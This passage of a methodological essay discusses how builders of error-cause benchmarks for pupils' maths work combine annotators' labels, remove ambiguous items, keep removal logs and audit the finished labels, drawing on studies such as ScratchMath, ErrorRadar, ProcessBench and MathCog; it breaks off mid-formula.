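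The method is better suited to combining labels from dozens of crowdworkers of uneven quality than from a handful of trained teachers. With seven categories, it has to estimate 42 separate error rates per annotator, and ScratchMath has only two middle-school logical reasoning errors, too few to support any of those estimates. When there are only two annotators and they disagree, their labels alone can't show who is right. The method can also rate annotators as accurate because they agree, even when they share the same error. A builder with a small team should use it to find doubtful items and have people settle them.

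### Cross-checks and "uncertain" flags

For ErrorRadar, Yan and colleagues combined cross-checks, discussion and expert decisions, but their paper gives different numbers of annotators in different places. In the main text, a team of around ten experts cross-checks the annotations twice, and an annotation lead settles inconsistencies. In one part of the appendix, one annotator works on each problem, another reviews the result, and the lead decides any remaining differences. Another part says at least three people annotate each item. They discuss disagreements using the guideline and adopt a majority or shared view where possible. An expert decides the rest, and the team drops items that nobody can settle.

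These accounts are compatible if the "three annotators" include the reviewers, but a review is weaker evidence than a separate label. A reviewer who has already seen the label "knowledge error" may accept it for the same reason that annotators accept a model's draft. The timetable also fits reviewing better than three full annotations, since writing the steps took about six weeks and checking them took about two.

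In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by AI agents. Its labels name the component responsible and the decisive step, not a category of cause, but its way of handling doubt would work for causes too. Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems, worked in three rounds:

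1. Each annotator inspected complete runs alone, labelled them, and marked every label as confident or uncertain.
2. All three reviewed every run that anyone had marked as uncertain. They discussed it until they agreed and didn't use majority voting.
3. Each annotator reviewed some of the others' labels. They reopened any that seemed inconsistent with the shared standard.

In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover. Chen and colleagues say the runs were "evenly distributed" among the annotators, which suggests about 73 each. But calculating alpha requires at least two labels on the same run, and other passages imply that several people labelled each run.

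An "uncertain" flag takes little effort to use and directs discussion to cases where annotators know they might be wrong, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. For example, under one of the benchmark's rules, if a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the error is attributed to that component. An annotator who forgets this rule may confidently choose the component that made the original error. If nobody else labels that run, only the third round could reveal the mistake, and only if the run is among those reviewed. It is safer to discuss every disagreement and every flagged item, and to check a random sample of the rest.

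### When one annotator's match is enough

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a much looser rule to label agents' failures. Their study accompanies Harbor-Index, a set of difficult tasks for AI agents published in September 2026. Annotators checked failed runs against a list of failure types and answered "match" or "no match" for each type, citing evidence from the record. If any annotator answered "match", that became the final label.

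The main text describes two annotators, 200 runs and 12 failure types. The appendix describes two panels of three annotators, 182 runs and 18 types, of which 12 reached a kappa of at least 0.5 between the panels. Both give an overall kappa of 0.66. Only one panel used three of the types, and Shi and colleagues grouped these with three other unreliable types under "Others" in the results.

They call the rule "recall-leaning", meaning that it favours finding failures over avoiding false ones. The cost can be large for rare failures. Suppose a failure type occurs in 50 of 1,000 runs, and two annotators each detect 70% of real cases but also report it in 3% of the other runs. If they err independently, the results are:

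| Rule | Real cases labelled | False cases labelled |
|---|---|---|
| One match is enough | About 46 | About 56 |
| Both must match | About 25 | About 1 |

If one match is enough, more than half of the labelled cases are false. With six annotators there would be even more. Requiring annotators to cite evidence should reduce false cases, but an annotator can quote a real error message and still misinterpret it.

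The loose rule is reasonable for a first search, when someone will review the matches and missing a failure would be serious, but it is riskier for reference labels. Shi and colleagues used their reference labels to tune a model that then labelled about 6,000 runs, and the model may have learned to repeat the false alarms. The rule also can't identify the single cause of a pupil's error, since it would accept both labels when two teachers disagree.

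### Unreliable annotators and drift

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) also removed the work of unreliable annotators from *MathDebugger*, which contains 6,000 mathematics questions and answers written by models, some of them faulty. Thirty graduate students labelled the items and ten reviewers checked the labels. Two people independently labelled each item before an expert review, and experts settled the remaining disagreements. The team excluded all labels from any annotator who matched the adjudicated labels less than 90% of the time. The work took two months and cost about $50,000, or a little over $8 for each item in the finished benchmark.

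With two labels per item and the work divided equally, each annotator would have labelled at least 400 items. Over that many items, an annotator with a long-run accuracy of 92% would fall below 90% by chance only about 6% of the time. If the team had checked only 50 items per person, it would have excluded such an annotator about one time in five.

An overall threshold can also miss a serious weakness. Of MathDebugger's 610 wrong answers, 61 have errors of expression, such as an incomplete answer. An annotator who labelled all 61 as logic errors and got everything else right would score exactly 90% on error types and would not be excluded. Builders should therefore check accuracy by category. They should also talk to annotators before excluding them, because an annotator who often differs from the experts may be careless, but may also have found a rule that the experts apply inconsistently.

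A good annotator's standard can also drift over time. In the first week, a teacher may label 7 × 8 = 54 a calculation error, as the guideline requires. By the fourth week, after seeing hundreds of similar slips, the same teacher may call them lapses of attention. If colleagues talk to each other and make the same change, agreement between them stays high, so the drift can go unnoticed.

Hidden control items can reveal when all the annotators drift together. The builder mixes items with settled labels, unmarked, into the normal work and compares each annotator's labels with the settled ones every week. Shared drift lowers the annotators' scores on these items even though they still agree with each other. Small weekly samples are noisy, and a fall from 18 correct out of 20 to 15 could easily be chance, so the builder should also check totals over several weeks and whether the mistakes run in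 the same direction.

Having annotators relabel some items checks whether they still apply the labels the same way. A teacher might relabel 60 items after three weeks, without seeing the earlier labels. Suppose 12 labels change. If the changes follow no pattern, the teacher probably finds those items difficult. If ten of the 12 move from "calculation" to "attention and detail", the teacher's standard has drifted. Teachers may remember an unusual page, so ordinary-looking work is better for this test.

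The third check tracks each category's share of the labels over time, so it needs no extra labelling. If items arrive in random order, each share should stay roughly constant. A teacher who labels 200 items a week and goes from marking 10 as attention errors to marking 24 has probably started applying the label differently, because chance would rarely produce such a jump.

When drift appears, the builder should find out when it began, retrain the annotator and have the affected items relabelled. Yan and colleagues held periodic sessions to recalibrate annotators and refine the guideline. Such sessions can correct drift, but if a rule changes, someone has to review the earlier labels that depend on it.

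### Keeping the separate labels

Many datasets keep only the final label, so an item all three teachers agreed on looks the same as one decided by two votes to one. Pandita and colleagues cite several papers that call for publishing each annotator's label. Users can then recalculate agreement, apply Dawid and Skene's method themselves, or check whether a model's mistakes are concentrated on items the teachers disagreed on. With Harbor-Index's separate verdicts, for example, they could count the failures that remain when at least two annotators must agree.

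The separate labels also make corrections easier. If a team later discovers that one teacher misunderstood the rule on copied numbers, it can recheck just that teacher's transcription labels instead of relabelling the whole collection.

The builder should save every label as the annotator first gave it, with a code in place of the annotator's name, the date, the guideline version, the line of evidence, any "uncertain" flag, and whether the annotator saw a model's draft. Labels given after a discussion or by an adjudicator should go in separate columns so that they don't overwrite the originals. Excluded annotators' labels are also worth keeping, clearly marked, because other researchers may want to check whether the exclusions changed the results.

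## Removing ambiguous and low-quality items

After discussion and adjudication, some items still have no label that the whole team would defend. Benchmark builders usually delete them. Deleting them makes the answer key more reliable but can make the benchmark easier than real diagnosis, because a teacher can't skip a pupil's mistake when its cause is unclear.

### Four reasons for removal

| Reason | Example | Defect or real feature of diagnosis? |
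|---|---|---|
| Unreadable input | A photograph too blurred to show whether the pupil wrote 24 or 29 | Defect |
| Flawed problem or answer key | The key gives 24 as the perimeter of a 6-by-4 rectangle, so a correct 20 counts as wrong | Defect |
| No determinable cause | The page shows only 6 × 4 = 24 | Real feature |
| Unresolved disagreement | After discussion, two teachers still choose different causes | Could be either |

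Builders should try to repair defective items before deleting them. A better scan may make a blurred page readable. A tutoring app will receive blurred photographs too, but they mainly test whether a model can read a page or ask for a better picture. Correcting the answer key may show that the pupil made no error, in which case the item doesn't belong in the collection.

An item is still sound when the page shows only 6 × 4 = 24. A good teacher would say "I can't tell yet" and ask the pupil a question, and a benchmark needs such pages to test whether a model would do the same.

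Unresolved disagreement is harder to classify because it can have several sources. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five causes of annotation problems: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, data with too little information, judgements that depend on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong people for the task. They suggest filtering the data only when it contains too little information. A disputed item may instead indicate that a boundary rule is faulty, as it can in a pilot round.

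Even where Harvey and colleagues would allow filtering, the builder of an error-cause benchmark can keep a page with too little information if the guideline includes the label "cannot be determined", because the page then has a correct label.

### How much builders remove

Song and colleagues don't say how many of the roughly 1,680 items they removed from ScratchMath had poor scratch paper and how many had no determinable cause or category. The models' scores would mean quite different things depending on that split. If 1,500 of the removed pages were poor, the teachers could identify the cause of the error on about nine in ten readable pages, and the benchmark covers most of what a teacher could read. If only 180 were poor, the teachers couldn't identify the cause on nearly half of the readable pages, and the benchmark leaves out much of the work a teacher would have to diagnose.

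*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains language models' solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level. Three people with doctoral-level expertise checked each solution for the first wrong step, if there was one. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the solution if no three agreed, and lost about 30% of solutions overall. Zheng and colleagues considered classifying errors by type intractable, so they only asked the experts to locate them.

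This rule probably discarded faulty solutions and answers to hard problems more often than others, because the experts agreed less readily on both. Among the faulty solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed immediately on 67% of those to grade-school problems but only 48% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection. For solutions without errors, the figures were 96% and 80%.

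*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers science and logic, labels types of error, yet its builders discarded only about 15% of solutions. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, its type and the reason. If they disagreed, they had two rounds to read one another's reasons and change or defend their labels. The builders dropped a solution if all three labels still differed, or if its final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error. Two matching labels were enough here, while ProcessBench required three, and some annotators may have given way without being convinced, so the lower discard rate doesn't show that types are easier to label than steps.

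For MathCog, Kim and colleagues removed whole topics instead of single items. Three teachers judged each pupil's response against a checklist of skills, and the researchers dropped every topic where all three agreed on less than 70% of verdicts. They dropped three of the 15 topics, which had 68%, 57% and 40% agreement, and kept one with exactly 70%. The dropped topics had between 50 and 57 responses each, so the difference between 68% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

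A cut-off for whole topics is also an imprecise way to remove doubtful verdicts. It discarded topics in which the teachers had agreed unanimously on an average of 55% of the verdicts, and kept topics in which they had disagreed on about 14%. The reason to drop a whole topic is that its problems all share a checklist, so low agreement across the topic suggests that the checklist is unclear. If the budget allows, though, it is better to rewrite the checklist and have the teachers judge the responses again.

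At the other extreme, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, removed only 3.8% of the cases they collected for ReaLMistake, a benchmark of language models' errors. They dropped responses that had faults outside their four criteria, such as bad grammar, and those whose correctness was a matter of opinion. They had designed the tasks so that annotators could judge responses objectively, for instance by checking whether a model had met each stated requirement. One annotator labelled each response and another verified the result, which probably exposed fewer disagreements than separate labelling would have. Someone collecting schoolwork can choose the questions but has much less control over how clearly pupils show their reasoning.

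| Benchmark | Before removal | After removal | Share removed | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScratchMath | About 3,400 items | 1,720 | About 49% | Poor scratch paper, or no determinable cause or category |
| ProcessBench | About 4,900 solutions | 3,400 | About 30% | No three of up to five experts agreed |
| MathCog | 796 responses | 639 | 20% | Teachers agreed on less than 70% of verdicts in the topic |
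| Coyne and colleagues | 456 items | 386 | 15% | Either annotator rejected the item |
| LSR-Ben | About 4,200 solutions | 3,595 | About 15% | All three annotators disagreed, or their verdict contradicted the answer key |
| ReaLMistake | About 940 responses | 900 | 3.8% | Faults outside the criteria, or a subjective judgement |

The starting figures for ProcessBench, LSR-Ben and ReaLMistake are calculated from the share of items removed. A low share isn't necessarily better, since it may mean the collection was clean, the question was easy or the builders kept doubtful labels.

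### Rejection is a judgement too

Annotators can disagree about whether to reject an item as well as how to label it. In a study of learners' English, Coyne and colleagues measured agreement on rejections separately and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 in the first batch, 0.54 in the second and 0.65 in the third. Alpha for choosing among 81 error tags was 0.79 in the third batch. Rejections are uncommon, so a few disagreements can lower alpha a lot, but these disagreements did affect which items remained.

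The researchers dropped 31 of the 228 items in the third batch. Given an alpha of 0.645, both annotators must have rejected about 16 of these, and only one rejected each of the other 15. Requiring both to reject an item would have removed about 7% of the batch instead of 14%.

People also disagree about defects that sound objective. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. To check the human labels behind it, a second author rated 50 random questions for each kind of flaw. The two authors agreed 84% of the time on whether a model could answer a question by a shortcut. For flaws in how a question was written, their lowest agreement was 85%.

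Builders should treat "reject" like any other label. The guideline needs a definition and borderline examples for each reason for rejection, and annotators should practise rejecting items in the pilot. When only one annotator rejects an item, a third person should decide whether to keep it, because dropping it automatically would give impatient annotators too much influence over what the benchmark contains.

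Agreement doesn't prove that an item is clear, either. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, describe a simple model in which all annotators agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. With *k* annotators and two equally likely labels, the chance that they all agree on a hard item is

2 × (1/2)^k,

or one half for two annotators and one quarter for three. Suppose two teachers label 1,000 items and disagree on 150. Under this model, about 300 items were hard, and the teachers agreed on the other 150 by luck. Deleting the disputed items would leave 850, of which about 18% would still be hard. If three teachers had produced the same number of disputed items, only about 50 hard ones would remain.

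Teachers don't label hard items at random. If they share a labeling habit, they will agree on more of these items than the model predicts, and filtering will remove fewer of them.

### How filtering can change which model wins

Removing ambiguous items can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a benchmark has 700 clear items and 300 ambiguous ones. The teachers who labeled the ambiguous items disagreed, and the builder used the majority label as the reference.

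| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 700 clear items | 80% | 76% |
| 300 ambiguous items | 40% | 60% |
| All 1,000 items | 68% | 71.2% |

Model B leads by 3.2 percentage points before filtering, and model A leads by 4 points afterwards. The ranking also depends on how strict the filter is. B leads whenever more than one item in six is ambiguous, so removing 160 of the 300 ambiguous items would produce a tie, and removing a few more would put A ahead.

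Filtering may still be right in this example, because B's advantage comes entirely from matching majority labels on items where teachers disagreed. If two of three teachers chose "conceptual knowledge" for a page that shows only 6 × 4 = 24, a model that also chooses it may be no better at identifying the pupil's error than one that chooses "problem comprehension". Including such items in the main score may reward a model for matching the teachers' guesses, which is a good reason to exclude them.

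However, B's 60% on 300 items is too high to be luck. If the teachers had picked at random between two causes, a model would match the majority about half the time. The majority labels must therefore follow some pattern that B has matched. The pattern could be faint evidence on the page that most of the teachers noticed, in which case B is better at diagnosis, or it could be a shared habit. To find out, a builder could obtain more work by some of the same pupils and check whether it supports the majority label.

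It is uncertain how often contested labels affect rankings in practice. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts' and crowdworkers' preferences between pairs of model responses. In one collection, the two groups' majorities chose opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven, but the ranking of the six models was the same with either group's labels. That is some reassurance for builders who only want to rank models that are far apart. But six models form only 15 pairs, and the reported interval is consistent with one pair changing places. The study also swaps one group's labels for the other's instead of removing items. Builders can test the effect of removal directly by publishing the ranking with and without the ambiguous items.

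### Changes in the mix of categories

Filtering rarely removes the same share of every category. A calculation error such as 7 × 8 = 54 is visible on the page, while a misunderstanding usually leaves less evidence. Suppose a collection contains 500 calculation errors, 250 comprehension errors and 250 conceptual errors, and the builder removes 10% of the calculation errors and half of each of the other two groups. Calculation errors would then make up 64% of the benchmark instead of 50%.

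A model that gets 80% of calculation errors right and 40% of the rest would score 60% on the full collection and about 66% on the filtered one, even though its ability in each category hasn't changed. Reporting accuracy by category avoids this problem if enough items remain in each. ErrorRadar has only 119 knowledge errors among its 2,500 items, so losing another 60 would hardly change the total but halve the evidence about that category.

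*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents act when a task carries risk, kept 243 of 251 sampled items. Of the eight it dropped, seven came from the part where annotators had to name the type of action an agent took, and one from the part where they judged what the agent's thoughts had detected. Removing so few items has little effect, but even this brief breakdown lets readers see where items were lost.

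Problem comprehension is the largest category among primary-school errors in ScratchMath, but readers can't tell whether this is because pupils make these errors most often or because teachers found their causes easier to determine. Publishing the draft and final categories of the removed items would help answer this.

### Keeping ambiguous items

The teachers who labelled MathCog answered yes or no to each question about a pupil's skills and marked the evidence as "evident" or "vague". Kim and colleagues dropped three topics, which left 3,036 answers, and the teachers had marked 227 of these as vague. The researchers asked 18 language models for the same two judgements and counted a response as correct only if both were right.

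Accuracy was 41 percentage points lower on vague verdicts than on evident ones. The models made 2,816 errors on the vague verdicts, an error rate of 69%. Most of these errors came from overstating the evidence. On average, the models called the evidence "evident" in 58% of the vague cases, which counted as wrong even if the yes or no was right. The low accuracy therefore reflects overconfidence more than the models' ability to judge the skill.

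The researchers sorted the errors by what had gone wrong. In the largest group, a third of the total, the model had inferred reasoning that the pupil never wrote down.

All 18 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the method would reveal the same weakness in any model that has it. Deleting the vague verdicts would have raised average accuracy by only about three points and removed the evidence of this weakness.

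If the evidence fits two causes equally well, the reference can list both, and a model gets credit for either. This would have helped with ScratchMath's written explanations. When Song and colleagues checked 70 of the marking model's decisions by hand, 88.6% were correct. In most of the incorrect ones, the model had rejected a plausible cause because the teachers hadn't listed it. These items had already passed the filter for indeterminate causes, which evidently missed some with more than one reasonable explanation.

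Accepting more than one label for an item makes guessing easier. With seven categories, a random guess is right 14% of the time if one label counts and 29% if two do. Teachers should settle the accepted labels before anyone sees the models' answers, because a benchmark builder who reads a fluent explanation first may be tempted to accept its label too.

A builder can give each label partial credit according to how many annotators chose it, instead of choosing one label as correct. If six of ten teachers chose comprehension, three chose conceptual knowledge and one chose "cannot be determined", those answers would get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

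Partial credit could reverse the result in the example of models A and B without removing any items. Suppose the teachers split 60 to 40 between two causes on every ambiguous item, and both models always choose one of the two. Model A would then earn 48% of the credit on those items and model B 52%. Overall, A would lead by 70.4% to 68.8%, because partial credit reduces the advantage of matching the majority.

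*STABLEVAL* (2026) tests a more elaborate version that estimates the probability of each label from the annotators' reliability. This method produced steadier rankings than majority vote when annotators varied a lot in reliability. On a dataset with 169 annotators and only moderate disagreement, every method gave perfectly stable rankings. On a dataset with few annotators, majority vote was slightly steadier, so the more elaborate method may not help projects that employ only three or five teachers.

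Kamoi and colleagues suggest that average scores from several annotators could be used to test models on ambiguous errors, but they expect this to be expensive and annotators who represent people in general to be hard to find. For pupils' errors, an average of teachers' judgments also doesn't measure how common a cause is. If 60% of teachers blame a misread question, this doesn't mean that 60% of the pupils who wrote that answer misread it.

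*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists moving difficult items to their own evaluation set as an alternative to deleting them. The builder would then report that model A scored 80% on the clear items and 40% on the ambiguous ones, while model B scored 76% and 60%. Readers could decide which result matters for their purpose.

Scoring ambiguous items as a separate subset is probably the best choice for most error-cause benchmarks, because it keeps the main score reliable and needs no extra annotators. The subset is more useful if models can answer "cannot be determined" and if that is the reference label for items where the teachers agree that there is too little evidence. Both scores should be reported together, because a model that always gave this answer would do very well on those items but fail on the clear ones.

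Builders can also keep ambiguous items and let users decide whether to exclude them. AURA-Eval kept 243 items, including 11 on which all three annotators had chosen different labels. It gives each of these a final label but records the annotators' labels separately, so users who distrust the final labels can find the 11 items and exclude them.

### A removal log

Whatever the builder decides to remove, users need to know about it. *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report this. It covers answer keys for Urdu exam questions rather than error-cause labels, but the same kind of record would suit either task. Two annotators answered almost all of the 17,565 questions, and the builders kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither flagged a problem or expressed doubt. That left 14,459. They removed 1,611 questions for disagreement, 1,247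 because an annotator had flagged a problem, 243 because one was unsure, and five because only one person had answered. A later check for duplicates removed another 1,700.

Tabassum and colleagues report 90% agreement after excluding the flagged and unsure questions. If those all counted as failures to agree, the figure would be 82%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might overestimate how often two annotators could agree on a question from the original collection.

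A log should separate disagreements that reviewers could not settle from those still awaiting a decision. In *FREA* (2026), a benchmark on whether proposed chemical reactions are feasible, two annotators had 168 disagreements. Joint review resolved 119, and *FREA* excludes the other 49, which it lists as awaiting adjudication. Those 49 may only need more time, so counting them as permanently ambiguous would be a mistake.

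For error causes, each entry needs the reason, the stage at which the item left the main set, its category and the number of items. An item can have several problems, so the builder should fix an order of priority and record one main reason, or the counts won't add up. The category has to be provisional. If annotators disagreed, the log should list both labels, and if nobody could read the page, it can give the school grade or topic instead. The log for an invented collection of 1,000 pupils' answers might look like this:

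| Reason | Stage | Provisional category | Items | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable input | Screening before annotation | None; 40 from primary school, 20 from middle school | 60 | Deleted |
| Unreadable input | Annotation | None; 20 from primary school, 5 from middle school | 25 | Deleted |
| Flawed problem or answer key | Annotation | None; 9 on fractions, 6 on geometry | 15 | Deleted |
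| No determinable cause | Annotation | "Cannot be determined", from both annotators | 80 | Moved to the ambiguous subset |
| Unresolved disagreement | Adjudication | Problem comprehension or conceptual knowledge | 30 | Moved to the ambiguous subset |
| Unresolved disagreement | Adjudication | Calculation or attention and detail | 10 | Moved to the ambiguous subset |
| Total | | | 220 | 100 deleted, 120 moved, 780 left in the main set |

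## Testing the finished labels

The teachers accept the label on each of the 780 items left in the main set of that invented collection. The labels can still be wrong, because so far the builder has compared the teachers only with one another.

Suppose the teachers agree perfectly on which pupils misread the perimeter question and which believe that perimeter is length times width. The builder can test these labels by asking the same pupils for the perimeter of a 5-by-3 rectangle, with the word "perimeter" in bold. A pupil who misread the first question should now answer 16, and one who holds the false belief should answer 15. If 70% of the pupils labelled "conceptual knowledge" answer 15 and only 10% of those labelled "problem comprehension" do, the labels separate two real groups. If both groups answer 15 equally often, the distinction is of no use to a teacher, despite the annotators'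 agreement.

Agreement is evidence that annotators label consistently (reliability). The follow-up question tests whether the labels describe what they should (validity).

### The case against relying on agreement

*Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that researchers in educational AI too often accept labels because an agreement coefficient is high. High agreement can hide superficial labelling, and it can lead annotators to settle on one reading when others are defensible. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who count only pupils who raise their hands as engaged. These annotators may agree almost perfectly and still miss every pupil who is quietly engaged.

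*Beyond Agreement* recommends five other approaches, some of which suit error causes better than others. In comparative judgement, raters decide which of two answers is better instead of scoring each one. This raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 on short answers in an experiment by Henkel and Hills. Error causes aren't ordered from worse to better, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Allowing several labels per item is more useful when the evidence fits two causes.

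A third approach is to have experts relabel doubtful items. Nahum and colleagues chose texts on which language models disagreed with the existing labels, and two experts labelled them without seeing the models' labels or the existing ones. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.486 before they discussed their differences and 0.851 afterwards. The figure from before the discussion is more informative, even if the texts were probably harder than average. Thomas and colleagues, however, present the increase as a gain in reliability.

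The fourth approach is to check whether labels predict something else, as the 5-by-3 question does. In one study of trainee tutors, scores on multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.42 with human marks for written answers on the same skill, and at 0.41 and 0.48 with marks from two language models. With 88 participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. A label can also predict an outcome for the wrong reason. *Modernizing Ground Truth* points out that if an annotator mistakes frustration for confusion, the label may still predict low performance, because the two often occur together. The paper therefore recommends testing whether a label predicts the specific type of error.

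Finally, researchers can test whether a system built on the labels improves learning. This result matters most to schools, but the test is slow and expensive. Pupils might also improve because of the extra attention, even if many of the labels are wrong. Most benchmark builders would do better to ask a few hundred pupils a follow-up question.

None of this makes low agreement acceptable. *Modernizing Ground Truth* itself concedes that "persistently low agreement poses clear risks" when an application needs stable estimates, and a benchmark score is such an estimate. If each item has one right label, two annotators who differ on an item can't both be right. So if they agree on a share *A* of the items, their average accuracy is at most

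(1 + *A*) / 2.

If two teachers agree on 60% of items, their average accuracy is at most 80%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. High agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both can choose the same wrong label. Many projects do not measure agreement at all. A review cited in the same paper found that 51.5% of articles on AI in higher education lacked any reliability measures or coding protocols.

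### Auditing a random sample

An audit estimates how many of the finished labels are wrong. Experts who didn't help build the benchmark relabel a random sample of items, using the published guideline and without seeing the existing labels or any model's draft. Someone then checks each item where an expert's label differs from the benchmark's to find out why.

| Source of the difference | Example | What to do |
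|---|---|---|
| The label | The pupil wrote "area = 24", but the annotator overlooked it and chose conceptual knowledge | Correct the label and check similar items by the same annotator |
| The guideline | Everyone sees that the pupil gave the brick's weight in grams, but no rule says which category that belongs to | Write the rule and relabel every unit error |
| The item | The page shows only 6 × 4 = 24 | Change the label to "cannot be determined" |
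| The new expert | The expert misread a digit | Keep the label and record the auditor's mistake |

The last row matters because auditors make mistakes too. One listener rechecked 197 clips for *TamilEOT* (2026), a collection of Tamil telephone speech, and got three wrong. The listener had disagreed with all seven original labellers on those three clips, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

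*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of labels that record whether the materials for each task in a cybersecurity benchmark are consistent. Two reviewers separately examined each of 90 tasks, drawn from 1,400 on which two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed, without seeing the labels or the models' reports. When a review conflicted with a label, the team went back to the source material and sometimes ran the software. They changed two labels, both of which had wrongly marked materials as inconsistent.

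Two errors in 90 is 2.2%, but the team had deliberately sampled more tasks from the categories of suspected inconsistency. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25. Weighting by the size of that group gives

(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%,

or about 12 wrong labels. The reviewers found no errors in the other 65 sampled tasks, but if those were a simple random sample, an error rate of up to about 4.5% would still be plausible. The team rightly declines to treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

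Labels for causes need more checking than labels for right and wrong. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, two reviewers checked all 1,000 records and a third settled disagreements. They changed 5 of the labels that called a run safe or unsafe and 67 of the labels that described how the agent had failed. If only the roughly 500 unsafe runs had failure labels, those changes affected about 13% of the failure labels, compared with 0.5% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. An audit that checked only whether pupils' answers were wrong could miss similar mistakes in the cause labels.

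*EgoIntent* (2026) reports a mostly careful audit of labels for short steps in videos. Three experts who had not worked on the original annotation examined the same 756 of 3,014 steps, and the team drew the sample before seeing any results. But the experts judged the published labels instead of writing their own, so the audit probably missed some labels that were plausible but wrong.

In *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the causes of its own failures. The researchers reviewed 100 of these labels and called them accurate but did not report an error count, so their review is weak evidence that the labels are reliable. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

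When an audit finds an error, the builder should search for others like it. For *LongBanana* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, experts corrected 3.34% of a random sample of 5,604 labels, and each error prompted checks of related labels. If an auditor finds one unit error in the wrong category, the builder should check the labels on all unit errors, because the annotators probably applied the same mistaken rule each time.

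Automatic checks also tend to miss such consistent mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages in a well-known collection of scanned documents. A common automatic method trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the annotators' mistakes. The human review took seven people about two years, so most builders will have to audit a sample instead. If auditors find 20 wrong labels in a random 200, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%.

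Builders can also test the auditors by adding a few items with deliberately introduced errors to an audit of schoolwork. For *LabCompiler* (2026), five biologists checked whether error categories matched defects that the builders had deliberately introduced into laboratory protocols. In schoolwork, such items would show how often the auditors recognise a known change, but not whether they can tell why a real pupil made an error.

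### What published human scores can show

Benchmark papers often report how well people do at the task given to models. To get this score, researchers have new people label the items and compare their answers with the reference labels. This resembles an audit of the labels, but when an answer and a label differ, the score doesn't show which is wrong.

In ScratchMath's classification task, people scored 78.4% on the primary school items and 81.5% on the middle school items. Song and colleagues don't say who these people were, how many items they labelled or whether they had read the teachers' guideline. Where the answers differed from the reference labels, the people may have made mistakes, or the reference labels may be wrong. The categories may overlap, or some pages may contain too little evidence to choose between them. GPT-4o's drafts may also have influenced the reference labels.

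People's written explanations matched the reference for 89.3% of primary-school items, 11 percentage points more than their categories did. They often seem to have recognised the same mistake as the teachers but put it in a different category, which would point to unclear category boundaries. This is only suggestive, because explanations can match without being identical, unlike categories. The gap for middle-school items was only 5 points.

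ErrorRadar's human scores are lower, with experts finding the wrong step in 69.8% of items and choosing the reference category in 60.7%. Yan and colleagues also give the experts' recall and precision for each category. Recall is the share of a category's reference items that the experts put in that category, and precision is the share of the experts' choices of that category that matched the reference. These figures and the size of each category give a rough estimate of how often the experts would have chosen that category across the whole benchmark.

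| Category | Reference items | Times experts chose it (estimate) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 395 | 410 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Calculation | 912 | 1,020 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning | 951 | 710 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 119 | 180 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Misinterpretation of the question | 123 | 175 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The estimates add up to about 2,500, the size of the benchmark, so the experts probably labelled all of it or a sample with the same mix. They chose "reasoning" about a quarter less often than it appears in the reference labels, and chose every other category more often. This is consistent with earlier reports from ErrorRadar's annotators that they had trouble telling reasoning errors from knowledge errors. Less than a quarter of the items that the experts labelled "knowledge" had the same reference label.

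These figures don't show which side was right. The experts may have misunderstood the categories, or the annotators may have used "reasoning" for whatever they couldn't place. The experts were also judging the annotators' reconstruction of the steps that led to each wrong answer. The 60.7% may be higher than an individual expert would have achieved, because three experts answered separately, then discussed their differences, voted if necessary and called in an adjudicator for difficult cases. Yan and colleagues say this produced "a refined ground truth dataset", so it is unclear whether the experts' answers also changed the reference labels.

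When new experts disagree with the reference labels, a builder can narrow down the cause by comparing the experts' separate answers. If the experts mostly agree with each other, the labels are wrong or depend on a rule the experts never saw. If they also disagree with each other, the problem is probably in the guideline or the items.

Models can also score higher than human experts. GPT-4o's recall on ErrorRadar's reasoning errors was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the experts. It may have been better at recognising faulty logic, or it may have tended to label errors as "reasoning", as the annotators did.

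### How label errors limit scores

Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, there are *K* categories, and a model diagnoses a share *q* of the errors correctly. If the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors and both are spread evenly over the wrong categories, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* / (*K* − 1).

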